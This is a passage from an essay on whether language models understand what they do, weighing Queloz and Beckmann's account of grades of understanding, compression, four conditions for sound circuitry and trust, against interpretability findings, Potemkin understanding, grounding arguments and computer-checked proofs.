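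The next grade consists of connections between features, as when the feature for Michael Jordan activates the one for basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call this state-of-the-world understanding. They also attribute it to Othello-GPT, which has to update its internal board after every move. Its understanding may be uneven, though, because researchers found that the network relied less on its board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough by then.

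A model reaches the highest grade, principled understanding, when a circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts with a procedure that generates them. The main example is the network that adds on a clock with 113 hours. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding an explanation, because it relies on true trigonometric identities, uses one principle for all the sums, and gets new sums right.

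If this is understanding, it is understanding of addition, not of the method. John Greco, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A map of Manhattan helps someone understand how the streets are laid out, but she understands the streets, not the map, unless she starts thinking about the map itself. The clock network's circuit is a vehicle, like the map. It represents numbers as angles, but nothing in it represents the circuit itself or why adding angles works.

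The network would also do badly on the test of new cases. A child who can work out the time eight hours after six on a 12-hour clock can learn to do the same on a 24-hour clock in a minute or two. The network's dials fit a 113-hour clock, and it would need more training to handle a 114-hour one. Beckmann and Queloz partly concede this by calling its understanding "crystallized". Fluid understanding would mean working out a new principle on the spot, which they said in 2025 was typically harder for language models than for people.

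They also warn that a large model contains a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. This suggests that memorised material and more general procedures are partly separate, so a model could understand one topic and merely remember another.

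### Kepler and the stenographer

The clock network replaced thousands of memorised sums with one short procedure, and some computer scientists think understanding is just this kind of compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression". In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) think Chaitin was nearly right.

Johannes Kepler found patterns in the motion of the planets that let him reduce two decades of Tycho Brahe's records to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records with shorthand, using patterns in how Brahe wrote, without learning anything about planets. For Queloz and Beckmann, to understand something is to have a mental model that shares its structure. Such a model lets one predict things, and one doesn't need to store what one can predict. They call compression the "shadow" of understanding because understanding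 produces it but isn't the same thing.

They express this with a formula from information theory. A model *M* compresses some data *D* if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*) < *L*(*D*)

where *L* is the length of a description in bits. *L*(*M*) is the cost of writing down the model, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the cost of writing down whatever the model fails to predict.

In the table of 10,000 sums, the totals run from 0 to 198, so each takes 8 bits and *L*(*D*) is 80,000 bits. The hundred one-digit sums take 5 bits each, or 500 bits, and we might allow another 1,000 for the instructions about carrying. Carrying predicts every total, so *L*(*D* | *M*) is zero and the whole description takes about 1,500 bits. If the table had twenty misprints, we would have to list them separately, at 14 bits for the position of each and 8 for the wrong total. That adds 440 bits, so the rule would still shorten the description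 from 80,000 bits to about 1,940.

A model should also predict cases that nobody has met yet, and Queloz and Beckmann describe the aim as finding the *M* that minimises

*L*(*D*_future | *M*) + λ*L*(*M*)

The number λ is the weight given to simplicity relative to accurate prediction. Queloz and Beckmann think people set it high for social reasons. We rely on pilots and doctors whose work we can't judge, and we usually see them handle only routine cases. Asking someone to explain what she is doing, or giving her a hard case, is a quicker way to find out whether she will cope with an emergency than watching her routine work. They think this is why we have a concept of understanding. The concept helps us decide whom to trust and learn from, so it favours understanding that people can put into a few sentences and teach.

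A network that only has to predict well is under no such pressure. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts accurately but is too complicated to communicate. Haiku's way of adding isn't very complicated, but Haiku couldn't communicate it either. On this view, its false story about carrying shows that we can't use our normal way of finding out whether it understands addition, not that it fails to understand it.

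The social part of this theory is plausible, though hard to test. The definition has trouble with simple machines. Queloz and Beckmann accept that a file-compression program is sensitive to patterns, but only to shallow ones, such as repeated strings of letters. A calculator's patterns aren't shallow in that way, because its circuit shares the structure of addition. Queloz and Beckmann limit their definition to "cognitive systems", but that excludes the calculator only if it isn't a cognitive system, and Hauser would say that it is.

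### A doctor's reasons for trusting a diagnosis

In their other paper of September 2026, the one with the jury that works in relays, Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who use AI can't avoid asking what it understands. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient and gets an unexpected diagnosis. The model's score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't help her much, because a model can do well on a benchmark by using shortcuts, and this patient is unusual. She might look at how the model did in similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she is trying to find out.

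Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answer about a disease has to ask how the model reached it. They need to know whether the answer depends on the causes of the disease, whether it would survive a change of wording, and whether it fits with the model's answers about treatment. Philosophers give these same tests for understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones will end up using the concept of understanding, even if they don't use the word.

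Their main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was disturbed vision, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question hadn't mentioned.

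Haiku could have reached its answer because those words often appear near the patient's symptoms in medical texts. But the researchers traced its features and found that the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's first choice became loss of appetite, which fits the bile disorder.

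This is good evidence that Haiku reached its answer through a diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it understands the disease. A medical student who has memorised the symptoms of each illness would also go from symptoms to illness to further symptoms, perhaps without knowing how high blood pressure affects eyesight. To test for understanding, researchers would have to look for features that represent how the disease produces its symptoms. Queloz and Beckmann say that tracing one answer can justify trust only in this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

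### Present, used and in control

Queloz and Beckmann use the term "sound circuitry" for features, connections and circuits whose structure matches the subject closely enough to give reliable answers when the model uses them. They say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if:

1. it contains sound circuitry for the task,
2. the case activates that circuitry,
3. the model applies it to the case correctly, and
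4. it controls what the model says or does.

A model can fail any of these conditions while meeting the ones before it. One network trained on Manhattan taxi routes sometimes produced turns that would require impossible streets. Vafa and colleagues, who built it, concluded that it had nothing like a true map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's internal activity. On long or diverted trips, the network represented the taxi's position on this map too weakly, so it sometimes picked the wrong junction.

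In other cases, a model has a circuit that works properly, but other mechanisms override it. Researchers found a circuit that detects whether an argument is valid from its form alone. Other mechanisms in the same model respond to whether the premises are believable, so the model tended to reject valid arguments with unbelievable premises, such as apples being institutions. Another model got almost every bracket-balancing problem wrong until researchers strengthened its more reliable mechanisms, which raised its accuracy to close to 100%.

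Good results can mislead too. A version of GPT-2 learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but it relied partly on which actors they named, and changing an actor's name often changed how it classified the review.

Because models work in this way, Queloz and Beckmann distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how strongly it influences the model's behaviour. They also warn against concluding that a model's method is unsound because a sound circuit is idle or because the model uses a rule of thumb. The model may be using another circuit that is just as good, and the rule may be part of a sound method, as Haiku's rough estimate is when it adds 36 and 59.

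The conditions turn a vague question into several that researchers can investigate, but they are too broad to define understanding. A calculator meets them because it contains a circuit that matches addition, pressing the keys activates the circuit, and the circuit controls the display. Queloz and Beckmann wrote their definition for language models, and could say that a calculator understands only a very narrow range of sums. But it is more natural to treat the conditions as a test of whether a method is working properly, which a machine can pass without understanding why its method works.

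### "Potemkin understanding"

In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme was. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a poem to complete in which the first line ended with "out", and GPT-4o ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly said they don't. The researchers called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

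Queloz and Beckmann think the name is unfair because GPT-4o had some real ability. It could explain the rule and recognise a breach of it, but neither ability affected the line it was writing. We can't tell from its answers whether the circuitry for writing rhymes was missing or was present but overridden by something else.

They are right that the model had part of what understanding involves, but Mancoridis and colleagues have a point about tests. A teacher who asks for a definition assumes that a pupil who can give it can probably also use it. That assumption fails for GPT-4o, so a good definition from such a model is poor evidence of anything else.

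In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) found that language models can succeed at a task more often than they explain it correctly, and the reverse. The models chose settings to make computer programs run better and settings for training neural networks, and explained their choices. In the task where most of the causes were hidden, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanation. In the task where the causes were easier to observe, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were equally coherent in both. With only two tasks, it is hard to be sure that the visibility of the causes made the difference, but the results are consistent with the behaviour of Haiku, which adds well but explains its method incorrectly.

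GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rhyme is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A model that drafts a poem and checks it before answering could recognise a bad rhyme and correct it. Venhoff and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model without training in long reasoning already had internal patterns for planning, checking and going back. Adding a simple program to choose which pattern to activate next closed most of the gap with a model that had that training. So newer models may be better at combining their separate abilities, but they are probably still uneven. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems can solve research problems in mathematics and yet assert that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. How often the newest models define an idea correctly and then misapply it remains to be measured.

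### Statistics, senses and experience

Some critics think a language model can be fully described as a device for calculating the probability of each possible next word. Emily Bender and colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Queloz and Beckmann accept the description but object that it fits a brilliant diagnosis and a ridiculous one equally well, so a doctor can't use it to decide which to believe. If the critics add that some statistical patterns track the disease and others don't, Queloz and Beckmann think they are implicitly bringing back the idea of understanding.

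Queloz and Beckmann have shown that the doctor must ask how a model gets its answers, but it doesn't follow that every satisfactory reply describes understanding. The doctor also trusts her thermometer, because its reading depends on the patient's temperature and on very little else. She needs to distinguish a thermometer that tracks temperature from one that doesn't, but she doesn't think the accurate one understands fever.

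Other critics say that understanding requires contact with the world. Some brain research supports this. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, report that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. They propose that these areas supply only a shallow understanding, based on how people use words, and compare them to early language models such as GPT-2. To understand a sentence deeply, the brain has to pass it to other areas that handle perception and movement or build models of minds, objects and places.

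The brain's language areas don't respond when people do arithmetic, so a person who adds 36 and 59 seems to rely on something besides them. But Casto and colleagues offer their proposal as a hypothesis and say the evidence that perception plays a role in understanding language is mixed. Deeper understanding, as they describe it, also depends largely on building models of what a sentence describes. A network could perhaps build such models without eyes or hands, as Othello-GPT does for its board.

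Consciousness is another possible requirement. Understanding often comes with a feeling that everything has fallen into place, and a machine may feel nothing. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conspiracy theorists can get a rich sense of understanding from very poor explanations. This is a good reason not to use the feeling as a test, but it doesn't prove that something with no experience could understand. Someone who thinks experience is necessary will not accept that a machine without it understands, whatever circuits the machine has.

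Nguyen suggests that people who argue about whether AI understands often agree on what the systems can do but disagree about what understanding requires. That seems true of these critics. It doesn't apply to people who think the question is pointless and say we should care only whether the outputs are good. They have a strong case when somebody can check the outputs.

### Proofs that a computer can check

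Suppose a model solves a research problem in mathematics, as Nguyen says some can, and writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anyone can then accept the result without trusting the model. The doctor needed to know how her model reached its diagnosis because she couldn't check the diagnosis herself, but Lean can check a proof wherever it came from. So Queloz and Beckmann's argument from trust doesn't apply here, and the people who call the question idle are right as far as trust goes. But checking the proof doesn't settle whether anyone could learn from the model why the theorem is true.

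On these accounts, understanding requires more than a correct proof. If nobody had found the proof before, the model can't have looked it up. Blind trial and error is also unlikely to produce a long proof, so something in the process must have picked out promising steps. On the view that understanding is a grasp of what depends on what, the model should also be able to identify which assumptions the proof needs and where it would fail without them. Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, but it doesn't test for this ability.

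If understanding a method mainly requires the ability to handle new cases, a good test would be to give the model another problem that needs the same ideas in a different form. Those who stress connections would instead require the model to be able to relate the proof to the rest of what it can do in the same branch of mathematics.

Compression is harder to judge. If the model later produced a much shorter proof, it might have found a better reason for the result, as Kepler would, or cut repetition, as the stenographer would. We couldn't tell which from the number of lines. To apply Queloz and Beckmann's four conditions, researchers would have to trace the model's internal workings as it produced the proof, which is a much bigger job than tracing how a model adds 36 and 59.

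Asking a mathematician to explain a proof is a sensible test of understanding when she found the proof herself, because people who can find a proof can usually explain it, and vice versa. If she publishes a proof that a model found, her colleagues may still ask her to explain it, but her explanation will test only her own understanding, not the model's.
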